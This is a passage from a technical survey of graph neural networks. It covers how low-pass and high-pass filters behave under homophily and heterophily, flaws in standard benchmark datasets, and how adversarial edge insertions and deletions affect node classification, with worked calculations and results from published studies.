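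These results assume that nodes of one class have similar neighbourhoods. Wang and colleagues show that variation within a class has the same effect as lowering the degree. This variation can be extreme in real graphs. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures the share of each node's neighbours that are in its own class. Homophilic graphs such as Pubmed contain some nodes whose neighbours are mostly from other classes, and heterophilic graphs such as Squirrel contain some whose neighbours are mostly from the same class.

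A small calculation shows why one filter cannot suit both kinds of node. Suppose the feature is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, apart from noise, and all nodes have the same degree. Some nodes have 80% of their neighbours in their own class, and others have only 20%. The table gives the gap between the classes, which is the average output for the second class minus the average for the first.

| Filter | Gap among nodes with 80% agreeing neighbours | Gap among nodes with 20% agreeing neighbours |
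|---|---|---|
| I (no edges) | 1 | 1 |
| Â | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| I + Â | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| I − Â | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The last two filters contain the same amount of noise, so each helps one group and harms the other. With Â alone, the gap changes sign. A node of the first class with 20% agreeing neighbours gets the value 0.8, as does a node of the second class with 80% agreeing neighbours. A classifier trained mostly on the larger group will misclassify the smaller group.

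Mao and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On Pubmed and on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, the GCN beat MLPs on homophilic nodes but lost to them on nodes where at most 40% of neighbours agree. On Squirrel, MLPs often beat the GCN on the homophilic nodes, which are the minority there. Models that use information from more than two steps away, including GPR-GNN and APPNP, improved on the GCN mainly on minority nodes.

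In a harsher test, Mao and colleagues trained only on majority nodes and tested on the minority. On Pubmed, the GCN's accuracy was 51.0% and an MLP's was 68.4%, whereas the GCN reached 89.2% on a random split of the same size. The minority nodes seem harder to classify from their features as well, since MLPs usually score about 86% on Pubmed. On the other three graphs, the GCN did better than the MLP. Contradictory neighbourhoods are therefore only part of the reason a GCN does badly on such nodes.

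One remedy is to choose a filter for each node. *Node-wise Filtering in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a set of GNNs with different filters and a gating model that weights them for each node, using the node's features and surroundings. Setting these weights is difficult because the pattern a node follows depends on labels the gating model does not have.

### Why the best response does not simply rise with heterophily

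The filters that Zhang and colleagues trained on synthetic graphs, described in the previous section, did not shift steadily from low-pass to high-pass as heterophily increased, although the rule of thumb implies that the best filter would. In a second experiment on such graphs, they divided the spectrum into five equal bands and trained a filter on each band separately. Which bands were useful depended on the level of heterophily, and they conclude that a filter has to adapt to the graph.

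This does not contradict the identity between h and frequency, which does not determine the spread around the average or account for noise in the features. The experiments are better evidence than Zhang and colleagues' accompanying proof. The proof gives a lower bound on a filter's average response, which cannot show how the best response changes with heterophily.

### Accuracy on clean graphs

Lei and colleagues compared several models on eight unattacked graphs, training on 60% of the nodes and averaging over ten random splits. The table shows results for four of the models. The GCN is broadly low-pass, FAGCN can subtract neighbours' features, and GPR-GNN learns its filter's response.

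| Graph | h | MLP | GCN | FAGCN | GPR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 74.9% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 88.3% |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 85.6% | 87.5% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 74.8% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| Cornell | 0.30 | 90.2% | 74.1% | 90.2% | 92.5% |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 46.7% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 67.1% |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 32.3% | 46.4% | 39.1% | 51.9% |
| Actor | 0.22 | 41.3% | 34.2% | 41.2% | 41.6% |
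| Texas | 0.09 | 89.5% | 80.7% | 89.2% | 93.4% |

On the three citation graphs, the flexible models gain at most 2.6 points over the GCN. Among the heterophilic graphs, averaging does harm on Texas, Cornell and Actor, where the GCN scores 7 to 16 points below the MLP. On Chameleon and Squirrel, the GCN scores 14 to 17 points above the MLP. Squirrel and Actor have the same h, so h alone could not have predicted this difference.

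GPR-GNN beats the GCN on Texas by 12.8 points, but the MLP, which uses only node features, beats the GCN by 8.8. About two-thirds of GPR-GNN's advantage could therefore come from a node's own features, which its weight γ₀ lets it use, rather than from high-pass filtering. On Actor, GPR-GNN is only 0.3 points better than the MLP.

In *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*, Luan, Lu and colleagues (2024) used this comparison to classify datasets. They tuned a GCN and a one-layer SGC, and compared each with the same network without the averaging step. Of 21 heterophilic graphs, they call ten malignant because both averaging models did worse on them, and six benign because both did better. The results for the other five conflicted. Texas, Cornell and Actor are malignant, and Chameleon and Squirrel are benign. They also retested eleven newer GNNs and found that most were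 not significantly better than the best simple model in any group.

### Faults in the standard heterophilic datasets

Much of this evidence comes from flawed data. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) examined the Squirrel and Chameleon datasets, whose nodes are Wikipedia articles classified by monthly traffic. They found large groups of duplicate nodes with identical traffic and outgoing links, including a group of 92 in Chameleon. Duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277. Because duplicates appear in both the training and the test data, a model can find a test node's label by recognising its neighbourhood.

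Removing the duplicates changed the ranking of the models. FSGNN, the best of 17 models on the original Squirrel at 68.9%, fell to tenth place with 35.9%. GPR-GNN rose from thirteenth to third, and FAGCN from fourth to first with 41.1%. A network that did not use the edges scored 36.6% on the cleaned graph, so the best model gained only 4.5 points from using them. In Luan and colleagues' study, the GCN scored one point below the MLP on the cleaned Squirrel. On the cleaned Chameleon, the GCN still led the network without edges by about three to four points in both studies.

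The duplicates weaken evidence on both sides of the argument. Ma and colleagues had cited the GCN's high scores on these two graphs as proof that it works well under heterophily. Chien and colleagues had found that GPR-GNN learned weights of alternating sign on Squirrel, but they too used the version with duplicates, so those weights may partly reflect the copies.

The problem with Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, three networks of university web pages, is that they have only 183 to 251 nodes. One of the classes in Texas has a single member. A test set of a fifth of Texas's nodes has about 37 pages, so each page changes accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. On Texas, Zhang and colleagues report 74.4% for the MLP, 58.7% for the GCN and 64.2% for GPR-GNN. GPR-GNN is ten points worse than the MLP in their results but four points better in Lei and colleagues' table.

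Platonov and colleagues built five larger datasets as replacements. In roman-empire, the nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, the edges join words that are adjacent or grammatically linked, and the classes are 18 syntactic roles. Its h is only 0.05, but this heterophily is partly informative because a word's role helps predict its neighbours' roles. The network without edges scored 65.9%. GPR-GNN scored 64.9% and FAGCN 65.2%, so being able to learn a high-pass filter did not help them. The best model, at 88.8%, was a graph attention network modified to keep each node's own vector separate from its neighbours'.

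Across the five datasets, standard GNNs took 13 of the 15 top-three places. The comparison favoured them somewhat, because Platonov and colleagues gave the standard models extra layers and skip connections, which carry a node's earlier vector past the averaging step. With these additions, the GCN scored 73.7% on roman-empire, while Luan and colleagues' plain GCN scored 48.9%, below their MLP's 66.0%.

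## What one added or removed edge does to each filter

Changing one edge moves the outputs of the low-pass filter I + Â and the high-pass filter I − Â by the same amount, in opposite directions. The filters differ in which edges do harm, which depends on whether a node's neighbours normally share its class.

### Equal and opposite changes

Let Â′ be the normalised adjacency after the attack and E = Â′ − Â the change. The identity matrix I does not depend on the edges, so it cancels:

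(I + Â′) − (I + Â) = E

(I − Â′) − (I − Â) = −E

For a signal x, the low-pass output therefore changes by Ex and the high-pass output by −Ex. The outputs of FAGCN's starting filters, εI + Â and εI − Â, change by the same amounts.

Adding an edge also lowers the entries of Â for the existing edges at its two ends, because it raises the degree of both nodes. Suppose every node has four edges and the attacker joins two unconnected nodes. The new edge gets the weight 1/√(5 × 5) = 0.2, and the weights of the eight existing edges at those nodes drop from 0.25 to 1/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.22.

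The equality also holds on average over many signals. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected squared change in a filter's output is the trace of KEᵀE, where K holds the average product of the signal's values at each pair of nodes. This trace is the same for E and −E because changing the sign of E doesn't change EᵀE.

Other pairs of low-pass and high-pass filters can react by different amounts. If a model applies each filter twice, the changes are 2E + F and −2E + F, where F = Â′² − Â², and these need not be the same size. The unnormalised filters A and D − A also differ. By the same paper's formulas, when an edge is inserted between u and v, the squared size of the change in output is x_u² + x_v² for A and 2(x_u − x_v)² for D − A. If the two classes have the values +1 and −1, a same-class edge does not change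 the output of D − A, while a cross-class edge changes it twice as much as it changes the output of A.

A large change in the output is not necessarily harmful, because it causes errors only if it moves outputs towards the wrong class. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also built an attack that maximises the expected change without regard to the labels. On Cora, 1,000 of its edge changes lowered a trained GCN's accuracy only from 80.1% to 77.9%, while 1,000 random changes lowered it to 78.3%.

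### Agreeing and opposing neighbours

Suppose a node of class +1 has four neighbours, and nodes of the other class have the value −1. For simplicity, the plain mean of the neighbours' values, m, replaces Â here. The low-pass output is then 1 + m and the high-pass output is 1 − m.

| Neighbours | Edge added | Mean m | Low-pass output | High-pass output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agree | None | 1 | 2 | 0 |
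| Four agree | To the other class | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Four agree | To the same class | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Four oppose | None | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Four oppose | To the same class | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Four oppose | To the other class | −1 | 0 | 2 |

For a node of class −1, every output has the opposite sign, so an output far from zero identifies the class and one near zero does not. Adding one cross-class edge takes the low-pass output from 2 to 1.6 when a node's neighbours share its class, and adding one same-class edge takes the high-pass output from 2 to 1.6 when they belong to the other class. Adding an edge that fits the existing pattern leaves both outputs unchanged.

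When all of a node's neighbours share its class, a high-pass filter outputs 0 whichever class that is, so the output holds no class information for an attacker to remove. If the attacker adds a cross-class edge, the output moves to 0.4, in the direction of the correct class. A model can therefore look robust on a homophilic graph because its filter had already discarded the information that distinguishes the classes.

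None of the outputs in the table changes sign, because a node's own value counts as much as all its neighbours' values combined. Real features are noisier, so suppose the node belongs to class +1 but has a misleading feature of −0.5. With four agreeing neighbours, the low-pass output is 0.5, which still gives the right class. Adding one cross-class edge reduces the output to 0.1, and adding a second reduces it to −0.17, which gives the wrong class.

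Same-class edges can also harm a model that only averages. When a node's neighbours belong to the opposite class, such a model can learn that a mean of −1 indicates the class +1. Adding a same-class edge then moves the mean to −0.6 and weakens the evidence. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025), in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, prove a general version for random graphs with two classes and a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Raising homophily reduces the error rate if same-class edges are more likely than cross-class ones, and lowering homophily reduces it if they are less likely.

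The same result held on real graphs. Removing cross-class edges from ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with homophily h = 0.67, improved a trained GNN, and so did removing same-class edges from Chameleon, where h = 0.23. An attacker would instead add those edges. The harmful edges are those that break the pattern the model learned in training, and the filter determines which patterns the model can learn.

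### The degrees of the two nodes

Adding a neighbour with the value x to a node with d neighbours changes their mean from m to

m + (x − m)/(d + 1)

If all d neighbours belong to one class and the new one belongs to the other, the mean falls by 2/(d + 1). The drop is 1 for a node with one neighbour, 0.4 with four and 0.2 with nine. For the average user on FB100, who has 77 friends, it is about 0.03. The high-pass output changes by the same amount, so a high degree protects both filters. Giving a node's own features a larger share of the output also reduces the effect, as Zhu and colleagues prove for homophilic graphs.

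A plain mean gives every neighbour the same weight, but a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges. Suppose a target with four edges gains a fifth. If the new neighbour previously had one edge, the GCN gives it a weight of 1/√(6 × 3) ≈ 0.24, counting self-loops, while the target's own features get 1/6 ≈ 0.17. If the new neighbour previously had 50 edges, its weight is about 0.06. An attacker can therefore give the new neighbour's features about four times as much weight by choosing the node with one edge instead of the node with 50.

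*Structack* (2021) reports a matching experiment in which GCNs were trained on graphs with 5% more edges. The added edges did the least damage when they joined pairs of high-degree nodes. Edges between nodes far apart in the graph did more damage than edges between nearby ones.

### Why insertion usually beats deletion

If a node has three agreeing neighbours and one opposing neighbour, their mean is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Adding an edge to a second opposing neighbour lowers the mean to (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, while removing the edge to an agreeing neighbour lowers it only to (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

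Both edits reduce the lead of the agreeing neighbours from two to one, but the mean divides that lead by five after insertion and by three after deletion. Insertion therefore does more harm whenever the agreeing neighbours lead by at least two. Deletion does more harm when the two sides are equal in number. With two neighbours on each side, for example, insertion lowers the mean from 0 to −0.2 and deletion lowers it to −0.33.

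If all the neighbours agree, deleting the edges to some of them leaves the mean at 1. Deleting all the edges leaves the node with only its own features, which is why *GUARD*, a 2022 defence paper, argues that deletion can at worst reduce a GCN to an MLP. The GCN could then do somewhat worse than a real MLP, because it learned its weights from smoothed features. *GUARD* also considers insertion the greater practical concern because, for example, customers of an online shop can buy new items but cannot erase their purchase history.

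To measure the difference, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a two-layer GCN and fixed its weights. They then tried every possible single-edge change at every node and counted the nodes whose predicted class at least one change could alter.

| Graph | Nodes changed by one insertion | Nodes changed by one deletion |
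|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.6% | 14.3% |
| Citeseer | 84.7% | 13.8% |

Allowing either an insertion or a deletion gave the same totals as allowing only insertions, so an insertion could break every node that a deletion could. The search covered every candidate edge at the target, so these figures do not depend on a surrogate model or on how well an attack algorithm works.

Adding an edge has a far stronger effect on Cora than the ±1 example suggests. One added edge changed the prediction for a node with 12 neighbours, even though every node within two steps shared its class and the formula above gives a shift of only 2/13 ≈ 0.15. In the example, the attacker can add only a neighbour with the value −1, whereas on Cora the attacker can choose among more than 2,000 nodes, some with features much more extreme than is typical for their class.

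Chen and colleagues measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. For a mean of n values it is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible, because one extreme value is enough. For a median it is 1/2. The high-pass filter subtracts the same mean that the low-pass filter uses, so the two have the same breakdown point. Real features are bounded, so one edge can still do damage, but only a limited amount.

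Allowing several deletions helps the attacker only a little. In *ATEX-CF*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for sets of deletions that change a GCN's prediction, and it found them for 54 of 280 correctly classified nodes on Cora (19%). They explain this with a model that sums the neighbours' contributions without dividing by the degree. If all the neighbours support the right class, deletions can only remove support, and the prediction stays the same as long as the node's own features and its weakest supporting neighbour are enough to sustain it. Each insertion can add opposition to the right class, so enough insertions will change the prediction.

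That argument depends on neighbours agreeing, but insertions also dominated on heterophilic Chameleon, where Nettack used an average of 4.73 insertions out of a budget of five changes per target. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022) found that insertion did more damage than deletion in node classification, but deletion was marginally stronger when the task was to reconstruct the graph's edges.

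### When same-class edges hurt a GCN

Zhu and colleagues worked out which edits harm a two-layer averaging network in graphs with any number of classes, C. Their two theorems rest on the following assumptions:

- A node's features are a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere, mixed with a constant.
- A share h of each node's neighbours belongs to its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
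- The model is a GCN without the ReLU that takes plain means, including self-loops. It trains on at least one node from each class.
- The target, the training nodes and their neighbours all have degree d.
- The attacker changes one edge after training. The node at the other end, here called the partner, has degree p, and the model classifies it correctly.

An edit is harmful if it reduces the target's margin, which is the score of its true class minus the highest score among the other classes.

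Theorem 1 covers graphs in which homophily h is at least 1/C, the level expected from random wiring. In these graphs, only edits that lower homophily are harmful. These edits either add an edge between nodes of different classes or remove one between nodes of the same class. Some of them do no damage. Edits at the target itself do more harm than edits one step away.

Theorem 2 covers all values of h, and the outcome depends on the degrees:

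- If d ≤ C − 2, only edits that lower homophily are harmful.
- If d is larger but p < (d + 2)(C − 1)/(d − C + 2), the same is true.
- If p is at or above that limit, only edits that raise homophily are harmful, provided that h < [p(d − C + 2) − (d + 2)(C − 1)] / [(d + 1)Cp].

Take five classes and a target with ten neighbours. The limit on the partner's degree is 12 × 4/7 ≈ 6.9, so the third case requires a partner with at least seven edges. For a partner with 50 edges, the bound on h is

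(50 × 7 − 12 × 4) / (11 × 5 × 50) = 302/2,750 ≈ 0.11

Random wiring would give a homophily of 0.20, so a same-class edge does harm only if the graph is strongly heterophilic. The bound falls to 0.04 when the partner node has ten edges, and it never exceeds 0.13, however many edges the partner has.

The proof also shows why the partner's degree matters. Rearranged, it makes the effect of adding a same-class partner proportional to

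(1 + pg)/(1 + p) + 1/(1 + d), where g = (hC − 1)/(C − 1)

The number g is 1 if all of a node's neighbours share its class, 0 under random wiring and −1/(C − 1) if none do. Because the network has two layers, the new edge brings in the average of the partner and its neighbours, which is the first fraction. The edge also brings in the partner's own features a second time, through the target's self-loop, and this adds 1/(1 + d). On a heterophilic graph, a hub's average consists mostly of other classes, so the sum can be negative. Linking the target to a hub of its own class then brings in mostly evidence for other classes.

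With five classes, this case has little practical importance. For a target with ten neighbours and any h below 0.11, averaging twice leaves less than 2% of the original difference between the classes. At h = 0.12 it leaves no difference, and the theorem does not apply. The theorem's features contain no noise, so the GCN can still classify perfectly from any difference that remains. With real features, it would have little accuracy for an attack to reduce.

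This case is realistic with two classes. If the target and the partner both have ten edges, same-class edges are harmful whenever h is below 0.40. At h = 0.1, averaging twice preserves about 40% of the difference between the classes, so the GCN still has a class signal that an attack can weaken.

The theorems cannot explain why adding edges is a more effective attack than removing them. The proof keeps the weights of existing edges constant when the attacker adds a new one, so adding and removing an edge have exactly opposite effects. The theorems also concern a network that averages, so they do not show which edges harm a high-pass filter.

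### The edges that Nettack chose

Zhu and colleagues then let Nettack change one edge for each of 180 randomly chosen targets per graph. The table covers the effective changes on targets that the surrogate GCN had classified correctly. The last two columns give the share of changes that lowered homophily, judged by the nodes' true classes and by the classes a GCN predicted on the clean graph.

| Graph | Effective changes | Insertions | Lowered homophily (true classes) | Lowered homophily (predicted classes) |
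|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap Patents | 51 | 100% | 65% | 100% |

On the three citation graphs, every inserted edge joined nodes of different classes, as Theorem 1 predicts. On FB100 only half did, which is what random pairing would give with two classes. On both FB100 and Snap Patents, whenever an inserted edge joined the target to a node of the same true class, the GCN had misclassified that node, so the edge still linked the target to a node assigned to a different class.

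The partners on FB100 and Snap Patents mostly had one or two edges, and none had more than five. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for Theorem 2, under which cross-class insertions are harmful when the partner has few edges. One would also expect this choice because a GCN gives such nodes more weight. On Snap Patents, with five classes and an h of 0.13, the theorem's other case could have arisen only between unusually well-connected nodes. If the target and the partner had equal degrees, for example, each would need about 25 edges, while the average node in the graph has about five.

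The perfect score in the last column is partly due to Nettack's averaging surrogate, which favours partners that a GCN assigns to another class. The experiment shows only which edges harm a GCN.

### Attacks that raise homophily

Zhu and Ai (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, found that attacks on the heterophilic Squirrel graph raised its homophily ratio, h. This is compatible with the Nettack results on Snap Patents, where most changes joined nodes of different classes. Inserting edges raises h whenever the share of same-class edges among them exceeds the share already in the graph. On Snap Patents, 35% of the inserted edges joined nodes of the same class, compared with 13% of the existing edges, so these insertions would have raised h too. A rise in h therefore does not show that the attacker was looking for same-class pairs.

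Zhu and Ai suggest that attackers are better described as linking nodes whose neighbourhoods have dissimilar features. They attacked Chameleon with Metattack and MinMax and compared the nodes at the two ends of each edge. The nodes' own features were about as similar across false edges as across genuine ones, but the summed features of their neighbours (AX) were much less similar across false edges, as were the two-step sums (A²X). After five or ten steps, oversmoothing made the two kinds of edge indistinguishable again. The one-step and two-step sums also separated false edges from genuine ones on homophilic Cora.

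This fits the rule that harmful edges break the existing pattern. On a heterophilic graph, a link between nodes of different classes can be normal, but a link between nodes with dissimilar neighbourhoods mixes neighbourhoods that the model must keep apart. The rule also explains why some established defences fail on these graphs. GCN-Jaccard, for example, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, but many of those edges are genuine.

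The accompanying theorem provides weaker support than the measurements. It describes how the attacker's loss changes when training updates the model's weights on a fixed graph, so it does not directly describe the effect of adding an edge. Its formula also multiplies the similarity of each pair of nodes by the product of their prediction errors, which can be positive or negative.

Zhu and Ai used their finding to build a defence called NSPGNN. It computes AX and A²X and builds two new graphs from each. The positive graph links every node to the nodes with the most similar sums, and the negative graph links it to those with the least similar. A low-pass filter then makes nodes more alike along the positive links, and a high-pass filter makes them less alike along the negative links. A separate channel carries each node's own features. The original edges, including any false ones, affect the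 result only through the choice of new links.

The table shows accuracy on clean graphs and after MinMax changed 25% of the edges. The third column shows results for NSPGNN without its negative graphs, and therefore without the high-pass filter.

| Graph | GPR-GNN | FAGCN | NSPGNN, low-pass only | NSPGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, clean | 71.0% | 69.9% | 72.9% | 73.8% |
| Chameleon, attacked | 38.4% | 34.5% | 51.6% | 53.1% |
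| Squirrel, clean | 51.3% | 52.6% | 59.9% | 62.2% |
| Squirrel, attacked | 30.5% | 23.3% | 39.6% | 41.5% |
| Crocodile, clean | 63.2% | 66.5% | 71.9% | 72.0% |
| Crocodile, attacked | 46.0% | 50.2% | 59.1% | 59.4% |

GPR-GNN and FAGCN can both learn high-pass filters, yet they lose 16 to 35 points. NSPGNN keeps a clear lead over them, but its high-pass filter adds at most about two points under attack. Most of the benefit comes from choosing better links and then smoothing along them. On Squirrel, NSPGNN loses 21 points, as many as GPR-GNN, so its lead there is no larger under attack than on the clean graph.

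The results for Chameleon and Squirrel probably also depend on the duplicate nodes that Platonov and colleagues found. Zhu and Ai seem to have used the original data, because NSPGNN's 62% on clean Squirrel is far above the 41% that the best model in Platonov and colleagues' study reached without duplicates. Duplicates share their outgoing links and so have similar neighbour sums, which means NSPGNN would tend to link each node to its copies. A false edge at one copy does not change the labels of the others. Platonov and colleagues did not report a count of duplicates for Crocodile, another network of Wikipedia pages from the same collection.

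## How more smoothing removes noise and increases exposure to false edges

On graphs such as Cora, a GCN is more accurate than an MLP because averaging over neighbours cancels some of the noise in the features. The same averaging lets a false edge change a prediction. Lowering the self-weight α, the share of a node's output that comes from its own features, increases both the smoothing and the exposure to false edges.

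### A calculation for one node

Suppose the feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and every node's value also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A node of class +1 has four neighbours, all of its own class. The model computes

output = α × own value + (1 − α) × mean of the neighbours' values

and predicts class +1 if the output is positive. When all nodes have the same degree, this filter's response is 1 − (1 − α)λ. At α = 1 the model ignores the edges, as an MLP does. At α = 0.5 it is the low-pass filter (I + Â)/2, and α = 0.2 is the weight that a GCN's self-loop gives a node with four such neighbours.

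An attacker now links the node to k random nodes of the other class. The neighbours' values then average (4 − k)/(4 + k), which gives

average output = α + (1 − α)(4 − k)/(4 + k)

The noise in the neighbours' values partly cancels, so the variance of the output is

variance = α² + (1 − α)²/(4 + k)

The probability of a correct prediction is Φ(z), where z is the average output divided by its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula for the best accuracy a linear GNN can reach.

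When α = 0.2, the average output on the clean graph is 1 and the variance is 0.04 + 0.64/4 = 0.2, so z = 1/0.447 = 2.24 and the accuracy is 98.7%. Adding two cross-class edges lowers the average output to 0.2 + 0.8/3 = 0.467 and the variance to 0.04 + 0.64/6 = 0.147, so z falls to 1.22 and the accuracy to 88.8%.

| Cross-class edges added | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (no edges used) |
|---|---|---|---|
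| 0 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 88.8% | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 80.7% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 82.7% | 84.1% |

The heaviest smoothing performs best on the clean graph, but it loses its lead at two false edges and falls below the edge-free model at three. Smoothing with α = 0.5 falls below the edge-free model at four false edges, when the neighbours are evenly split between the classes. Their mean then carries no information about the node's class, so any weight on it only weakens the node's own evidence.

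The best self-weight after an attack adds k false edges is 1/(5 − k), for k up to 4, which gives 0.2 on the clean graph, 0.33 after two false edges and 1 after four. A designer who doesn't know k has to guess the best self-weight. Of the two smoothing models in the table, the one with α = 0.5 has the higher average accuracy if the four-edge attack hits more than about 18% of nodes.

The calculation understates the damage an attacker could do, because it picks false neighbours at random from the other class, whereas an attacker would pick extreme ones. About one node in 44 of class −1 has a value of −3 or lower, and two edges to nodes with a value of −3 cut the accuracy to 42% at α = 0.2 and 74% at α = 0.5. In a real GCN, the self-weight also shrinks as a node gains neighbours. With eight neighbours it is 1/9, and the accuracy after four random false edges is 63%, compared with 72% for a fixed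 α of 0.2.

Real nodes have hundreds of features. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that n independent, equally informative features multiply z by √n. This raises every accuracy in the table that is already above 50%, but doesn't change which self-weight is best in each row. The calculation also leaves out learned weights (and therefore poisoning), repeated averaging, and genuine neighbours from other classes.

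### A theorem about self-weight

Zhu and colleagues prove a related result. Their Theorem 3 keeps the assumptions of the two theorems in the previous section and compares one layer of the same averaging network with a layer that uses a fixed self-weight:

((1 − α)Ā + αI)XW

Here Ā takes the plain mean of the neighbours. The theorem applies if h exceeds 1/C and α exceeds 1/(1 + p), where C is the number of classes and p is the partner's degree. For p = 4, α must exceed 0.2. Under these conditions, any single edit that harms the target reduces its margin by less in the second layer than in the first.

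The proof contains a formula for the damage. On the clean graph the margin is 1, and one harmful edit lowers it by

(1 − α)(C − 1) / (p × [C(h + α(1 − h)) − 1])

With seven classes, h = 0.8 and p = 4, the drop is 0.25 at α = 0.2, 0.14 at α = 0.5 and 0.03 at α = 0.9.

The formula gives an ideal self-weight of 1, which would mean ignoring the graph. This is because the theorem's features contain no noise, so it accounts for the exposure to false edges that averaging brings but not for the benefit of removing noise. The proof also covers only one layer, although the theorem is worded for layers of a two-layer network.

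A larger self-weight can weaken the class signal on heterophilic graphs, which the theorem excludes. With two classes and h = 0.1, the neighbours' mean has the opposite sign to the node's own value and 0.8 times its size. At a self-weight of α = 0.44, the two cancel and the class signal disappears. A model avoids this if it can learn separate weights for the node and for its neighbours.

### Models that keep a node's own features apart

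Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend combining a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors separately. They list several existing models that do this in different ways:

- GraphSAGE joins the node's vector end to end with the mean of its neighbours' vectors, then multiplies the result by a learned matrix. This amounts to one matrix for the node and another for the neighbours.
- H2GCN also has a separate channel for nodes exactly two steps away. Its final classifier receives the node's original vector alongside the results of every round of averaging.
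- CPGNN starts from class scores based on the node's own features. In each round it adds the neighbours' scores to these, after multiplying them by a learned matrix that describes which classes tend to link to which.
- APPNP mixes a fixed share α of the node's initial scores into every round.

The first three can learn how much to rely on neighbours, whereas APPNP's user sets α in advance.

To test the design, Zhu and colleagues ran Nettack three times against 60 randomly chosen targets per graph. The original Nettack procedure instead picks nodes that a GCN classifies correctly, which would have inflated the GCN's clean accuracy. The attacker could change edges at the target itself, with a budget equal to the target's degree. Every model had two layers and 64 hidden units, and trained on 10% of the nodes.

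The table shows accuracy on the targets.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoned | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8% | 23.9% | 18.3% | 85.0% | 5.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 44.4% | 36.7% | 84.4% | 33.3% |
| H2GCN | 82.8% | 45.6% | 38.9% | 87.8% | 44.4% |
| CPGNN | 81.7% | 52.2% | 47.2% | 82.8% | 60.0% |
| APPNP | 72.2% | 67.8% | 58.3% | 86.7% | 79.4% |
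| MLP | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.2% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

GraphSAGE, H2GCN and CPGNN are within about a point of the GCN's accuracy on the clean Cora graph, but 18 to 29 points more accurate after poisoning. Clean accuracy varies by up to ten points between sets of targets, well below the gaps after poisoning.

APPNP's result needs a caveat because Zhu and colleagues set its self-weight α to 0.9, while a common choice is 0.1. At 0.9 the filter passes at least 86% of every frequency on Cora, so the model is close to an MLP. In the one-node calculation, α = 0.9 gives 86.6% on the clean graph and 84.1% after four false edges, so neither true nor false edges have much effect. APPNP likewise had the lowest clean accuracy of the GNNs in the table on Cora, about ten points below most of them.

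GraphSAGE-SVD adds a defence that replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version before averaging. The same defence raises the poisoned GCN's accuracy from 18.3% to 53.3%. GraphSAGE leads the GCN by 18 points with or without the defence, which suggests that the separate channel and the simplified matrix protect in different ways.

Zhu and colleagues tried adding the GCN's self-loops before and after that defence's simplification step. Adding them afterwards makes the self-weight much larger relative to the other entries. At one strength of simplification, both versions classified 66.1% of Cora's targets correctly on the clean graph. After poisoning, the version with the larger self-weight classified 67.8% correctly and the other 48.9%. The two versions differed only in when the self-loops were added, so this is better evidence for Theorem 3's main idea than a comparison between GraphSAGE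 and H2GCN, which differ from a GCN in several ways.

A separate channel doesn't guarantee robustness: GPR-GNN and FAGCN also have one but scored only 21.7% and 26.1% on poisoned Cora. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls GraphSAGE highly vulnerable. In its experiments with two Nettack changes per target, GraphSAGE scored lower than the GCN on Cora (59.1% against 65.6%) but much higher on Pubmed (76.9% against 28.3%). The two studies' results may differ partly because GraphSAGE was already seven points behind the GCN on the 2024 study's clean Cora graph. Zhu and colleagues also switched off GraphSAGE's random sampling of neighbours. APPNP beat the GCN on both graphs in both studies.

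### Why most models fell below the MLP

Nettack's budget was large enough to make half of a target's neighbours false. In the one-node calculation, every model that uses the neighbours becomes less accurate at that point than the model that ignores them, even if the false neighbours are chosen at random. Nettack chooses them to cause misclassification, so the neighbourhood becomes evidence for the wrong class. On FB100, which has two classes, the poisoned GCN classified none of the targets correctly, whereas random guessing would have got about half of them right.

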